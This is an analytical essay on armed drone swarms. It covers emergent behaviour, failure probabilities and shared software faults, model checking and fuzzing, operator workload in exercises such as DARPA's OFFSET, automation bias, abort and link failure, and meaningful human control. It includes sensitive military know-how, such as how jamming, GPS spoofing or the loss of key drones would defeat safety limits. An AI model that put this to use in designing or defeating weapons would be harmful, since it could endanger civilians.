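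Designers know the odds of any randomness they add deliberately, and they can remove it if it causes trouble. Reynolds used a random number generator that he could restart to repeat a run. A swarm could similarly store its random numbers so that engineers could reproduce its random choices afterwards, but this would not help the operator predict them beforehand.

More testing helps least when an enemy interferes with the swarm. Testers can use known decoys and jammers, but the enemy will look for tricks they missed. Even a thousand successful trials only show how the swarm performs in the conditions tested. Verbruggen expects prediction to be even harder when one emergent swarm meets another.

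### What "emergent" means

A swarm's emergent behaviour can be planned, though people sometimes use the word "emergent" to mean that nobody planned it. Reynolds chose the rules for his boids so that they would flock. He couldn't derive each flight from the rules, but he could run the program and see that the boids flocked. Some boids also ruined his scenes close to a deadline, and that behaviour was emergent too, but he hadn't expected it.

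*Physics-Informed Modeling and Control of Emergent Behaviors in Robot Swarms* (2026) treats emergence as something to engineer. In one of its examples, a swarm keeps a formation in open space, narrows into a line to pass through a corridor, and then recovers its formation. These changes arise from local interactions between the robots, but engineers want them and look for ways to regulate them. If engineers had tested the manoeuvre in many corridors, it would be odd to call it unforeseen just because nobody could calculate it from one robot's rules.

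Tests cover only the conditions that someone thought to include, so it would be useful to be able to derive a swarm's behaviour from the rules its individual drones follow. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method for explaining how individual rules lead to group behaviour. According to Verbruggen, programmers often work by trial and error, making small changes until the group does what they want. An engineer who has tuned a swarm this way may know that it passes through a corridor but not know what it would do at a fork.

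Hälterlein found that military and engineering documents describe emergence as both a promise and a problem. The promise is that a swarm can adapt without waiting for orders. When a few drones appeared to crash in the Perdix test, officials praised the group's ability to rearrange itself and keep covering the area. The problem is that the same freedom can produce unwanted behaviour. He cites a 2016 study in which the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, considered it difficult to predict whether a group's adaptive responses would help or harm a mission.

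In his view, the influence that members of a swarm have on one another makes the group both adaptable and hard to predict. A small local change can have a disproportionately large effect on the whole. Failures can start within the swarm, in its interaction with the operator, or when it encounters surroundings its designers did not anticipate. He concludes that neither a supervising human nor advance programming can eliminate the risk of unintended attacks.

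That conclusion is plausible, but Hälterlein uses the word "swarm" only for self-organising groups, so his argument does not automatically apply to forty drones under a central planner. He also relies on documents, which cannot show how often swarms fail. Even if nobody can eliminate the risk, it may be small, and better design may reduce it.

His account of the commander's dilemma is more useful. If she intervenes too little, the swarm may act against her intentions, but intervening too much takes away the adaptability the army bought it for and may even cause the behaviour she wanted to prevent. Military planners therefore have to ask how much emergence they need and which kinds they can allow, and their answers could differ for each kind of decision. With the forty drones, they might let spacing and routes emerge, restrict the bidding to guns that a human has approved, and forbid any drone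 to attack an object just because its neighbours have gathered over it.

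## Can a swarm be reliable when its individual drones are unpredictable?

A swarm can be reliable even if nobody can predict what each drone will do, provided that the drones do not all fail at the same time. Daniel Trusilo goes further in the Lieber Institute series and argues that unpredictable drones can make a swarm more reliable because they are harder for an enemy to defend against. He offers no data for this. Simple probability supports the first claim, but only under conditions that a real swarm may not meet.

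### Forty drones and eight sectors

Suppose the operator's box contains eight search sectors, and each of the forty drones independently picks one at random. A guess about which sector drone 17 will search has a one-in-eight chance of being right.

The group is much easier to predict. Each sector gets five drones on average. The standard deviation, which measures how widely results spread around the average, is √(40 × 1/8 × 7/8), or about 2.1, so a sector will usually get between three and seven drones.

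The main danger to the mission is an empty sector, because a gun there could escape. The chance that all forty drones miss a particular sector is (7/8)⁴⁰, or about 0.5%. There are eight sectors, so the chance that at least one is empty is about 3.8%. With eighty drones, it falls to about 0.02%. The swarm then almost always covers the whole box, even though Drone 17 is as hard to predict as before. Insurers rely on the same effect when they forecast a year's total claims without knowing which customers will make them.

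A central planner could send exactly five drones to each sector and leave none empty, so the example does not show that randomness itself improves the search. But random choice has the advantage of needing no messages.

### When drones go wrong together

The calculation for the forty drones assumes that their choices are independent. Without independence, averages are unreliable, as they are for an insurer whose customers all live on one street, where a single fire may reach every house. Correlation measures how strongly the drones' choices are linked, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if all the drones always pick the same sector.

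If the choices of each pair of drones have a correlation of only 0.1, the standard deviation grows by a factor of √(1 + 39 × 0.1), or about 2.2, where 39 is the number of other drones in the swarm. It rises from 2.1 to about 4.6, while the average stays at five drones per sector. A sector with ten drones, or with none, would no longer be surprising.

A software error would produce exactly this correlation if it sent the whole swarm to the same randomly chosen sector in one mission out of ten, and the drones chose independently in the other nine. The chance of at least one empty sector would then be about 13%. Doubling the swarm to eighty drones would reduce it only to about 10%, because the additional drones would have the same error.

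Drones in a swarm often have the same software, so they share any programming errors. They may also have the same camera and image-recognition program. If low sun causes one drone to mistake a tractor for a gun, another approaching from the same side may well do the same. Jamming can cut off every drone in range at once. An army could reduce some of these risks by mixing drones with different sensors and software, but it would then have several designs to test and maintain.

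In *Safety in Numbers*, Winfield and Nembrini (2005) wrote that a swarm has no common-mode failure point, a single fault that could disable everything, because it has no central command. An enemy can't disable such a swarm by destroying its leader, but the argument leaves out the software that identical robots share, where one fault could affect them all. Their analysis covered only random faults in individual robots, and they considered design errors in the swarm as a whole much harder to analyse.

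A US Navy exercise in May 2025 may have involved a shared fault. The Navy was trying to launch 30 drone boats when boats using Lattice, Anduril's autonomy software, rejected their inputs and idled. Law in Action's *When Do You Know You Are a Clown?*, a blog post relaying a Wall Street Journal report, adds that personnel were still towing boats ashore at nine the next morning. The Navy said it had handled the exercise safely. The OECD's *Anduril's AI-Powered Drones and Weapons Fail in Tests and Combat* (2025) lists other press reports of the same failures, with summaries written by software. These sources don't establish the cause, or that the boats coordinated as a swarm. But if several boats with the same software stop at the same time, a common cause is more likely than separate breakdowns.

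### Mission success and harm

Winfield and Nembrini distinguish reliability from safety, which they define as "not doing the wrong thing". A test that counts only destroyed guns does not measure safety in this sense.

Suppose each of the forty drones makes one strike, and each strike has an independent 1% chance of hitting a wrong object, such as a tractor. The swarm would then make an average of 0.4 wrong strikes per mission, and the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.99⁴⁰, or about 33%. The swarm might still destroy all six guns in every mission that includes a wrong strike.

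Redundancy reduces the risk that a job goes undone, but each additional armed drone is another opportunity for a mistake. Eighty drones, for example, almost never leave a sector empty, but if all eighty strike, the chance of at least one wrong strike rises to about 55%.

Now suppose all the errors come from one shared fault, which occurs in 1% of missions and makes all forty drones hit wrong objects. The expected number of wrong hits is again 0.4 per mission, so the two swarms would look equally dangerous in a report that gave only the average. But the first swarm would hit a wrong object every few missions, while the second might complete a hundred missions without error and then hit forty wrong objects in the next.

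Requiring two drones to agree on an object before either attacks it would guard against independent errors. If each drone were wrong 1% of the time, both would be wrong together only once in 10,000 cases. The check would not catch a shared fault, because the second drone would make the same mistake as the first.

A shared fault is also much harder to find by testing. To be 95% confident that an error occurs less than 1% of the time, testers need about 300 error-free trials. If strikes are independent, eight missions with forty strikes each provide 320 trials. If one fault affects every strike in a mission, each mission counts as only one trial, and testers need about 300 missions. A manufacturer that reports thousands of successful strikes should therefore also report how many separate missions they came from and how much the conditions varied.

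### Robots that hold the others back

The examples so far treat a failed drone as one that is missing or makes its own mistake. A failed drone may also interfere with the others, particularly if it has only partly failed.

Winfield and Nembrini examined this possibility for a swarm of small wheeled robots that stay within radio range of one another, move towards a beacon and surround it. They listed six kinds of fault in a robot, such as a broken motor or radio, and worked out how each would affect five group behaviours. Of the thirty combinations, fifteen had no effect and nine had a minor one. In the remaining six, the healthy robots tried to stay connected to robots that could not move but could still communicate, which slowed or stopped the swarm.

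A robot that failed completely did the least harm, because the others avoided it as an obstacle. The analysis was mainly reasoning, supported by simulations, and it assumed that only a few robots had failed.

Winfield and Nembrini also showed how much a reliability figure depends on what counts as failure. If a swarm fails only when every robot breaks down, its reliability is 1 − pᴺ, where p is each robot's chance of breaking down and N is the number of robots. Ten robots that each break down 10% of the time would all do so once in ten billion cases. They rejected this formula because the swarm's behaviour requires several working robots.

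In another model, they counted the swarm as failed if even one robot had the anchoring fault. When each robot had a 10% chance of complete breakdown and a 0.1% chance of the anchoring fault, the most reliable swarm had only three or four robots. By the same formula, a swarm of forty would be about 96% reliable. They sensibly attached a "health warning" to this result, since one anchored robot does not always stop a swarm.

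In *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems* (2013), Jan Dyre Bjerknes and Alan Winfield tested the problem with ten real robots, small wheeled e-pucks that had to move as a group towards an infrared beacon. Each robot could detect whether the beacon was visible, but not its direction. Robots that saw it kept slightly further from their neighbours than those in shadow, and this difference moved the whole group towards the beacon. The effect required at least five robots, so the movement was emergent in the strict sense.

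The researchers then disabled one or two robots and measured how long the rest took to leave them behind. They did ten runs for each kind of failure.

| Failure | Average time to leave the failed robots behind |
|---|---|
| No slowing effect, for comparison | 328 seconds |
| One dead robot | 387 seconds |
| Two dead robots | 453 seconds |
| One robot with failed motors | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with failed motors | 1,279 seconds, with success in only six of ten runs |

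One robot that failed completely barely slowed the group, while one that lost only its motors more than doubled the time. With two robots whose motors had failed, the swarm broke down completely in four of ten runs. Even in the six successful runs, up to three working robots stayed behind with the failed ones. Ten runs is a small sample, and the times varied widely, but the difference between the effects of complete and partial failure is too large to dismiss.

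Bjerknes and Winfield then estimated the reliability of larger swarms. A larger swarm moves more slowly and has further to go to get clear of a failed robot, so the time this takes grows in proportion to the swarm's size. More robots also mean more failures in the same period. If each robot runs for eight hours on average before failing, and the swarm can cope with 10% of its robots failing, a swarm of twenty has a reliability of about 0.9 and a swarm of forty only 0.5. If the robots last 24 hours on average, a swarm of seventy reaches 0.9. Using robots that run longer before failing would therefore help this swarm more than adding robots.

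The figure of 0.5 is weak evidence about the forty drones in the artillery mission. The model extrapolates from ten robots that moved at about twelve centimetres a minute, and it treats every failure as the worst kind. A drone whose motors fail would fall out of the sky rather than hold the others back. However, the model also assumes that robots fail independently, so a shared fault could make a real swarm less reliable than the model predicts.

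A drone that partly fails could disrupt an armed swarm more than one that crashes. Suppose the drones bid for targets in an auction, and drone 17's bomb release jams but its radio still works. It could win the bid to attack a gun, fly there and fail to attack, while the other drones stay away because the job appears taken. If drone 17 had crashed and stopped transmitting, another drone might have replaced it. Designers could cancel a winning bid after a set time, but only if they had thought of this fault beforehand.

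Bjerknes and Winfield limit their general conclusion to teamwork, in which the result depends on several robots interacting. In parallel work, each robot can do the job alone, and more robots do it faster. One mission may include both kinds of work. Searching eight sectors is mostly parallel, so extra drones are useful spares. Flying in formation or relaying messages across a ridge is teamwork, so a faulty drone can do more damage.

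More recent research keeps the distinction. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) accepts that swarms tolerate some failures because they have spare robots and no central controller, but concludes from earlier experiments that they also need active ways to handle partly failed members. Bjerknes and Winfield had suggested something like an immune system, with robots recognising and isolating a faulty neighbour. They expected recognition to be difficult because a partly failed robot may behave normally in most respects.

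Outside the laboratory, a stopped drone can cause trouble unless the others can detect and avoid it. During a US naval test off California in July 2025, one drone boat stalled. While officials were trying to fix a software glitch, another hit it, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water, according to The Japan Times (2025). The boats came from different manufacturers and may not have been coordinating.

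### What model checking can prove

Model checking, a method from computer science, examines every state that a mathematical model of the swarm can reach, whereas ordinary tests only sample what the swarm might do. Engineers write a rule, such as "no drone ever leaves its assigned area", and a program searches the model for a violation. If it finds one, it can show the steps that led to it. If it finds none, the rule holds throughout the model.

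Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely an outcome is in a model of the swarm. For example, it could establish that the modelled chance of a sector still being unsearched after thirty minutes is below 1%. The method suits swarms because engineers need to know only how likely drones are to move from one state to another.

Model checking also runs into Verbruggen's state space explosion, which the survey *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* (2018) says can be "crippling". If each of forty drones can be in one of six states, such as searching or avoiding a collision, there are 6⁴⁰ combinations. Engineers can avoid most of this by tracking only how many drones are in each state, not which ones. That leaves about 1.2 million combinations, which a computer can handle.

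This shortcut, called a counting abstraction, treats the drones as interchangeable. *Robotics and Integrated Formal Methods* (2018) points out that it covers only swarms whose robots all behave alike. A drone with a jammed bomb release no longer behaves like the others. Engineers can add a state for "jammed", but only if they have anticipated the fault. The simplified model may also omit details that matter for safety. For example, it might show that five drones are attacking but not that one of them is over a village.

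Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, compared such a model with simulations and real machines. Five robots had to find and move carriers in a mock cloakroom without entering a zone in front of the fire exit. The researchers ran 1,000 trials in a simple simulator and ten in a detailed one that included friction, collisions and sensor noise. They used the averaged results to build models for the PRISM model checker. They also ran five trials with physical robots. All the trials, simulated and physical, lasted 200 seconds.

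PRISM showed that the robots broke the rule and produced a counterexample in which a robot was in the forbidden zone by the eleventh time step. The robots also broke the rule in the detailed simulation and in the physical experiments, so all three methods showed that the design was unsafe.

The two models and the physical trials gave different estimates of how unsafe the swarm was. A robot was in the forbidden zone for 14 of 200 time steps in the model based on the simple simulation, and for 46 in the one based on the detailed simulation. In the physical trials, the average was 73 of 200 seconds. No more than one robot at a time was supposed to enter a buffer zone, but the swarm broke this rule for an average of 11 seconds in the detailed simulation and 44 seconds in the physical trials. Abeywickrama and colleagues attribute such differences partly to random movement and small inaccuracies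 that build up during a trial. Five physical trials are too few for a precise estimate, but an army that relied on the simulated figures would have underestimated the problem.

A proof about a model is therefore only as reliable as the numbers put into the model. PRISM can calculate the exact consequences of a 1% recognition error rate, but it cannot determine whether the real rate on a dusty evening is 1% or 10%. If the engineers wrongly assume that errors are independent, PRISM will give an exact answer for a model that does not match the real swarm. Averaging the trials before building the model adds another risk, because the average may hide a rare and dangerous run.

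Engineers can also start with the rule and let software construct a control program that satisfies it. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes a clear trend toward this approach and cites work on underwater vehicles and other robots. The guarantee again applies to the model. Perception is particularly difficult because engineers can write the edge of the operator's box as coordinates but have no comparable formula for telling a gun from a tractor in a camera image.

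### Searching for failures

Shared faults may be too rare to appear in ordinary test flights, so some engineers search for them with fuzzing. A fuzzing program runs a system under many unusual combinations of commands, timing and conditions to find those that make it fail. *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) applied fuzzing to the control software of small drones in simulation. It looked for the smallest combinations of conditions that caused eleven labelled failures. A developer can use such a result to fix a mistake in every drone that runs the same software, though the study did not test swarm behaviour.

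*Framework for Discovering GPS Spoofing Attacks in Drone Swarms* (2026) extended the idea to simulated swarms of five, ten and fifteen drones. Its search program looked for false satellite-navigation signals that would cause a crash, and found collisions with obstacles and between drones. An error in one drone's position can therefore endanger its neighbours. Designers can try to correct the problems the search finds, though it can miss some.

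*Temperament Engineering* (2026) proposes swarms whose robots differ in traits such as boldness and sociability. It recommends simulated scenarios of increasing difficulty, ending in a rehearsal of the whole mission, partly because the same mix of robots may not perform equally well in different surroundings.

In 2020, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli described swarm technology as "rather brittle", and there is still little evidence from outdoor tests. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (Phillips, Tran and Bradley, 2026) surveyed 330 papers on swarms and similar systems. Only 8% reported any outdoor experiments, and only 1% involved more than three drones outdoors.

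Their own experiment used eight drones outdoors. About every half-second, each drone calculated a box containing all the positions it could reach in the next four seconds, allowing for errors in its measured position and speed. It broadcast the box to the others. If a drone received a box that overlapped its own, it braked and hovered. Each drone needed to know only the limits of where the others could be, not exactly where they would fly.

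To test the system, the researchers interrupted a tracking mission and ordered all the drones to fly to the same point at the same height. This imitated a shared fault in which one wrong command would make the whole swarm collide. The system detected all 140 forced collisions, on average 3.2 seconds before impact, although only about 60% of the messages arrived. This result is good evidence that a swarm can stay within a safety limit when its communications are poor and its drones' paths are uncertain.

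The evidence is somewhat weaker than the number 140 makes it look, because that number counts flights by individual drones, and the swarm of eight flew only six times. Drones that fly together also share the same weather, radio conditions and software, so their results are not fully independent.

A similar problem affects the calculation for lost messages. Phillips and colleagues reason that if each message has a 40% chance of being lost, the chance of losing five in a row is 0.4⁵, or about 1%, so at least one will arrive about 99% of the time. This assumes that the losses are independent, but a jammer or a hill could block all five messages. If false satellite signals caused a position error greater than the 1.5 metres the researchers allowed for, the boxes would also be in the wrong place.

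The radio network also limits how large a swarm the method can handle. The researchers estimate that each drone's computer could check a swarm of almost 4,000, but the radio channel would become congested at a much smaller size, as Swarmer's network did. Designers might have a drone stop whenever it has received no signal from its neighbours for several seconds, but an enemy could then halt the swarm by jamming its radio.

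Engineers could adapt this approach to other limits that a drone can measure, such as the boundary of the operator's box or the end of her thirty minutes. A drone could turn back whenever any of its possible positions was outside the boundary, regardless of the route it had taken. This check can't be used to determine whether the object inside the box is a gun. Identifying the object correctly still depends on how well the drones recognize objects and how often all forty would make the same mistake.

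## How far can one operator steer and stop a swarm?

In military exercises in 2021, one trained commander directed a swarm of about a hundred robots, some of them simulated, by giving orders to groups and leaving the details to software. This is fairly good evidence that one person can steer a large swarm, but much weaker evidence that the same person could check every attack or stop all the robots in time if something went wrong.

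### Five ways to influence a swarm

An operator can choose a behaviour for the whole group. Verbruggen expects armies to rely mostly on "playbooks" of ready-made behaviours, such as searching an area. To change the behaviour, the operator has to recognise what the swarm is doing and know what the new behaviour will look like. She can send the order in a second, but the drones then need time to coordinate and move. At 20 metres per second, a drone needs more than four minutes to cross the five-kilometre box in the artillery mission.

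A playbook also limits the operator to what its designers thought of. Verbruggen compares two American air defence systems. Commanders of the naval Aegis system write their own rules for each mission, while operators of the land-based Patriot pick from pre-programmed modes and have less room to adapt. If an operator can give freer orders, the swarm has to do more interpretation. In 2020, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli thought a swarm could go to an area, look for red objects and surround them if programmers had defined "red thing" beforehand, but they considered an order like "take that hill" unreasonable.

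A second method is to change a parameter, such as the minimum distance between drones. Each drone can apply the new value as soon as it receives it, but the group takes longer to settle. The operator would have to predict how a small change in every drone alters the whole swarm, which is so hard that engineers set most parameters during development. Boundaries are easier to understand, but the operator needs an up-to-date map of where civilians are to draw one, and drones outside a new boundary need time to fly back.

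An operator can also steer one or a few drones and let the others follow. She then has to see where the leaders are and whether the rest are following. Continuous steering works only if the radio link has little delay, and a change of course takes time to spread from neighbour to neighbour. Software can produce a similar effect with virtual objects, such as a predator that the drones avoid. Verbruggen considers this less suitable for novices because it requires a close understanding of how the swarm will react.

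Approving proposed strikes gives the operator a more direct say over targets. In CODE, a programme of the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, unmanned vehicles recommend actions, which a supervisor can approve or reject. The supervisor can also tell the group to collect more information. An approval takes effect when the message arrives. For a strike, the supervisor would need a recent, clear picture of the object and its surroundings. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli report that CODE's manager did not consider it a swarm and compared it to a basketball team.

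Finally, the operator can abort, either by ordering the drones not to fire or by calling them back. A drone can stop its attack as soon as it receives the order, unless it is about to hit, but flying home may take minutes. A drone flying at 20 metres per second covers the last hundred metres in five seconds, which leaves the operator little time to notice a mistake and react. She also needs a report from every drone to know that the order has worked. Verbruggen cites researchers who doubt that an operator could always abort the mission of a swarm that began to act dangerously.

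### Why attention to each drone runs out

An old rule of thumb estimates how many robots one person can manage by dividing the time a robot can work alone by the time it needs from its operator. If a drone works alone for five minutes and then needs thirty seconds of attention, one person can manage about ten. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olson and Wood used this rule, and in their simulated search tasks the benefit of extra robots levelled off at about eight. The limit depends heavily on the task, but an operator who supervised forty drones one by one during a thirty-minute mission, and did nothing else, would have only 45 seconds in total for each.

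Julie Adams, a roboticist at Oregon State University, told IEEE Spectrum that in earlier research people's workload rose with the number of ground robots, and their performance often fell. *Multi-Agent Autonomy* (2021), a paper by a team that explored underground spaces for a DARPA competition, reports that the workload of the team's single supervisor rose substantially as the fleet grew. The team had planned for very little human involvement. But at the first field event the paper describes, the supervisor noticed that robots were sometimes reporting the wrong type of object or the wrong location. Leaving the robots alone would have reduced the supervisor's workload but let those errors through.

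In *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) tested how well people keep track of a swarm whose size changes. They recruited 34 people online for two studies with groups of 4 to 24 simulated drones. In each seven-second clip, drones in four colours flew across the screen and one vanished. Participants named its colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

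Participants generally found a swarm that had just grown by two drones no more tiring than one that had stayed the same size, and sometimes less. A swarm that had just shrunk by two was as tiring as the constant one or more so, as if the earlier effort had carried over. These small changes hardly affected accuracy, but after a change of eight drones, accuracy fell if the swarm had grown and improved if it had shrunk.

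This matters for a swarm under fire, which may lose drones or split and rejoin. An operator may feel no relief just after the swarm loses two drones, and may miss more when a large group suddenly rejoins. But the participants were not trained operators, and they only watched. Hunt and colleagues acknowledge that software could often report a vanished drone automatically, leaving people to give orders and deal with unexpected problems.

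### One commander and a hundred robots

The most realistic test of a single commander comes from OFFSET (OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics), a DARPA programme for swarms in cities. For its final exercise, in November 2021, teams sent drones and small wheeled robots into a mock town at Fort Campbell to gather intelligence, then find and secure a high-value target. One team's commander, wearing a virtual reality headset, started a plan prepared in advance and added orders, such as surveying a building. The commander could choose the vehicles for each order or let central software pick suitable ones nearby. According to Oregon State University, Adams, who worked on the project, compared the commander to a quarterback who picks a play and makes minor adjustments.

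In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) concluded that one person can. They estimated the workload of two commanders every five seconds over twelve shifts, using measurements that included heart rate, breathing, posture and speech. Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377, or about 3%, were high enough to count as overload.

Some periods were harder than average. On a day when visitors were watching, the commander had to keep as many vehicles moving as possible. During the first 35 minutes, 16% of the estimates showed overload while the commander tried to free blocked vehicles and launch more. Later that morning, the commander was overloaded for more than three and a half minutes while trying to work out how many vehicles were still active.

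The longest overload, four minutes and fifteen seconds, came the next day, when the network and software kept failing and the team was restarting the system with just thirty simulated vehicles. Faults can evidently strain a commander more than the number of vehicles does. One commander also described feeling "red lined" when the software could not be trusted to allocate vehicles because it mixed real drones with simulated ones. The commander had to pick each vehicle by hand, knowing a mistake could endanger staff near the launch area.

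The study's evidence for its "Yes!" is weaker than it first appears from the 3% figure. Both commanders had helped develop the system and used it for several hours a week. On the visitors' day, the commander deployed 74 real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and the total reached 103 only after simulated ones joined. Other people changed batteries, monitored safety and passed on instructions.

The study also could not measure visual workload directly, because the headset left no room for an eye tracker. Adams and colleagues instead used an average from a model of a different task. They expected vision to be a main source of workload, but this average could not rise when the commander had more to look at, so the result may understate overload.

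A larger limitation for armed swarms is that printed tags stood in for enemies, bombs and civilians. A robot read a tag and looked up what it represented, so nobody had to decide whether a blurred shape was a gun or a tractor. The exercise showed that a commander can send a hundred robots around a town, but it did not test whether the commander could judge their targets. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes another OFFSET system, fielded with the aim of letting one operator command more than 150 vehicles, but adding vehicles does not test that judgment either.

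### When a command makes things worse

An operator with time to intervene may still do harm by intervening at the wrong moment. Researchers call it "neglect benevolence" when a swarm does better if its operator waits before giving another command. Verbruggen gives the example of a swarm that has partly broken up, where repeated orders to join together could fragment it further.

Suppose the forty drones have split into two groups, and the operator orders them to meet in the middle of the box. The nearest drones turn first, so at first the swarm looks more scattered. She concludes that the order has failed and chooses a new meeting point. Some drones receive the second order and change course, while others still follow the first and pull their neighbours along. If she had waited a minute, the swarm might have come together without the second order.

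To time her commands well, an operator needs to know what state the swarm is in and what it will do next, which people find difficult. According to Verbruggen, operators often judge a swarm by its visible shape, which does not always show how well it is performing. When drones decide by exchanging messages, the operator may not be able to see how close they are to agreement. Radio delays also mean that her screen may show where the drones were several seconds ago.

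A better display could help with some of this. In the OFFSET system, the commander could point at a vehicle to see its battery level, its current task and whether its data was up to date. But a display cannot show how an emergent swarm will react to a command if even its designers do not know. Verbruggen therefore lists inherent unpredictability as a separate obstacle, alongside cognitive load, poor interfaces and broken communications. She concludes that swarms may be unsuitable for missions that need constant control or quick decisions, which would rule out many military uses.

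That conclusion does not hold for every design. Neglect benevolence mainly concerns commands whose effect depends on how the drones interact. An order to withhold fire need not depend on this, if each drone obeys it whatever its neighbours are doing. Designers could make such an order safe to send at any moment, even if the operator should wait for the swarm to settle before sending orders about formation. She would need to send it immediately if a drone were diving at a tractor.

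### Forty approvals in a minute

If forty drones each propose a strike within a minute, the operator has a second and a half for each proposal. Checking the image, looking for people nearby and considering whether the strike is worth the risk might take her twenty seconds. At that rate she could check three proposals in the minute, and checking all forty in that time would take fourteen operators. If she approves all forty anyway, they will be recorded as human decisions even though she had no time to assess most of the strikes.

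Automation bias, the tendency to accept what a machine suggests and overlook evidence against it, makes this worse. Good software may strengthen the habit. Suppose 39 of the 40 proposals are correct and the other, the tractor, should be rejected. An operator who approves everything will be right 97.5% of the time, and she will learn from experience to see checking as pointless.

Verbruggen warns that operators under stress may work on a "mental autopilot", ignoring ambiguity and doubt. They may also trust a machine too little and reject good proposals. Supervising is less tiring than steering, but operators can get bored and lose attention more easily. If an emergency then forces them to take over, they first need time to understand the situation.

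*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026), a review of research on people who work with drone swarms, cites the concern that requiring a human in the loop can encourage "rubber-stamping" and move blame from designers and institutions to the person at the screen. That person becomes a "moral crumple zone", absorbing blame as the front of a car absorbs a crash. *Designing for Meaningful Human Control in Military Human-Machine Teams* (van Diggelen, van den Bosch and colleagues, 2023) similarly argues that if a system gives someone a moral decision without enough time or information, that person was never in control.

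We cannot tell from these arguments about people's likely behaviour how many bad strikes a trained operator would miss. An army could measure this in exercises by mixing false targets into the proposals, varying the number of proposals per minute and counting how many false targets the operator rejects. If she rejects nine in ten at three proposals a minute but only two in ten at forty, the army would know roughly at what rate her approval stops being a real check. It could then make the software hold back new proposals until she has dealt with the earlier ones.

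Some engineers want "adaptive autonomy", in which software takes over more tasks when body sensors suggest that the operator is overloaded. Longo warns that operators may not understand why the level of autonomy has changed, and that people who rarely make difficult decisions may lose the skill. The operator of an armed swarm would be overloaded when it proposed many possible targets at once, so software that took over target selection at that point would remove her judgement when she had the most targets to judge. It would be safer for the software to take over routes and battery changes.

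### When the radio link fails

The OFFSET teams lost contact with their vehicles even though no enemy was trying to jam their signals. One day, in strong winds, drones of an older model began falling almost as soon as the commander launched the mission. The commander's display was receiving no data from the vehicles, and the commander could not give orders until a change of settings restored the connection. The first attempt to recall the drones came about six minutes after launch. The next day, two commanders working together lost contact with the vehicles, and the team had to restart the network more than once.

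An armed drone that loses its link to the operator follows the default its designers chose. A drone that needs approval before each attack will not attack, but one that may attack unless the operator objects within ten seconds will go ahead, because she can no longer object. The two arrangements look almost the same on her screen while the link works.

A partial failure is harder to handle. If each of the forty drones has an independent 99% chance of receiving an abort order, about one abort in three will fail to reach at least one armed drone, which will carry on. Resending the order helps against random losses, and drones that receive it can pass it on, but neither helps much if a jammer has cut off part of the swarm.

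Designers can make permission to attack expire, so that stopping a drone doesn't depend on the abort message reaching it. For example, a drone might fire only if it has received a signal from the operator within the last ten seconds. Any drone that loses contact would then stop attacking within ten seconds, but an enemy could also stop the attack by jamming the signal.

### Limits set before launch

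An operator can also control an attack in advance by limiting its area, duration, target type and number of strikes. Van Diggelen and colleagues call this prior control, and recommend making as many moral decisions as possible this way and keeping real-time control for last-minute changes. Prior control leaves more time to think than real-time control but relies on older information. Whether limits set in advance are enough to make the operator responsible for what follows is a separate moral question.

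Limits set in advance can still apply when the link fails, because the drones can store them on board. But each limit depends on something that can also fail.

| Limit | What a drone needs to obey it without the operator | How the limit can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Area | Its own position | False satellite signals put it in the wrong place |
| Time | A working clock | Civilians arrive before the time is up |
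| Target type | A camera and recognition software | The software takes a tractor for a gun |
| Number of strikes | A count shared with the other drones, or an allowance of its own | Separated groups each use the full number |

A limit on the number of strikes is the hardest to enforce in a swarm. Suppose the operator allows six strikes in total, and a ridge separates the 40 drones into two groups that cannot communicate. If each group keeps its own count, the swarm could make twelve strikes. Designers could prevent this by giving six particular drones permission for one strike each. But if the enemy shot down those six, the other 34 would not be allowed to strike.

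A small box and a short period reduce the number of people who could be harmed, however badly the drones recognise objects, but they don't protect anyone who enters the box during that period. If a bus drives in after the link has failed, only the limit on target type protects it, and that protection depends on how well the software recognises objects. Cutting the period from thirty minutes to ten would reduce the chance of a bus arriving in that time, but also the chance of the drones finding the guns.

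## Does meaningful human control require predicting each drone?

None of the main accounts of meaningful human control requires an operator to predict each drone's flight, but they do require people to have some grasp of what the weapon will hit. They differ on whether an operator who has set only a bounded area, a time limit and a type of target knows enough.

### The critics' argument

The critics' argument has two premises and a conclusion:

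1. A person controls a weapon only if she can foresee and limit its effects.
2. The operator of a swarm cannot foresee what each drone will do.
3. Therefore, she does not control the swarm.

The first premise has broad support. *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) and the ICRC, holds that the law requires "reasonable certainty" about a weapon's effects and the ability to limit them. The second premise is often true, at least for swarms that coordinate by auction or by emergent rules.

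But the conclusion depends on the unstated premise that each drone's acts are the effects that matter. This is false of many acts, such as choosing which edge of the box to search, but a drone firing at a tractor is the kind of effect the operator had to foresee.

British military doctrine once defined autonomous aircraft as having predictable overall activity, though their individual actions may not be predictable, much as defenders of swarms now describe them. This definition shows that at least one defence ministry could accept unpredictable individual actions without concluding that the system as a whole was out of control. It doesn't show that any real swarm behaves this way, particularly in a town, where unexpected events are common.

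### Shells, soldiers and mines

Artillery is a clear counterexample to the argument as it stands. Suppose a battery fires forty shells at an enemy position, with half landing within 100 metres of the aim point and nearly all within 300. The gunners can't predict where any one shell will land, and they can't call it back. Few people would conclude that they have no control over their weapon. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, point out that people have been unable to stop projectiles in flight since they first threw rocks at each other. In their view, trained operators can still have effective control because they understand how the weapon works and what its limits are.

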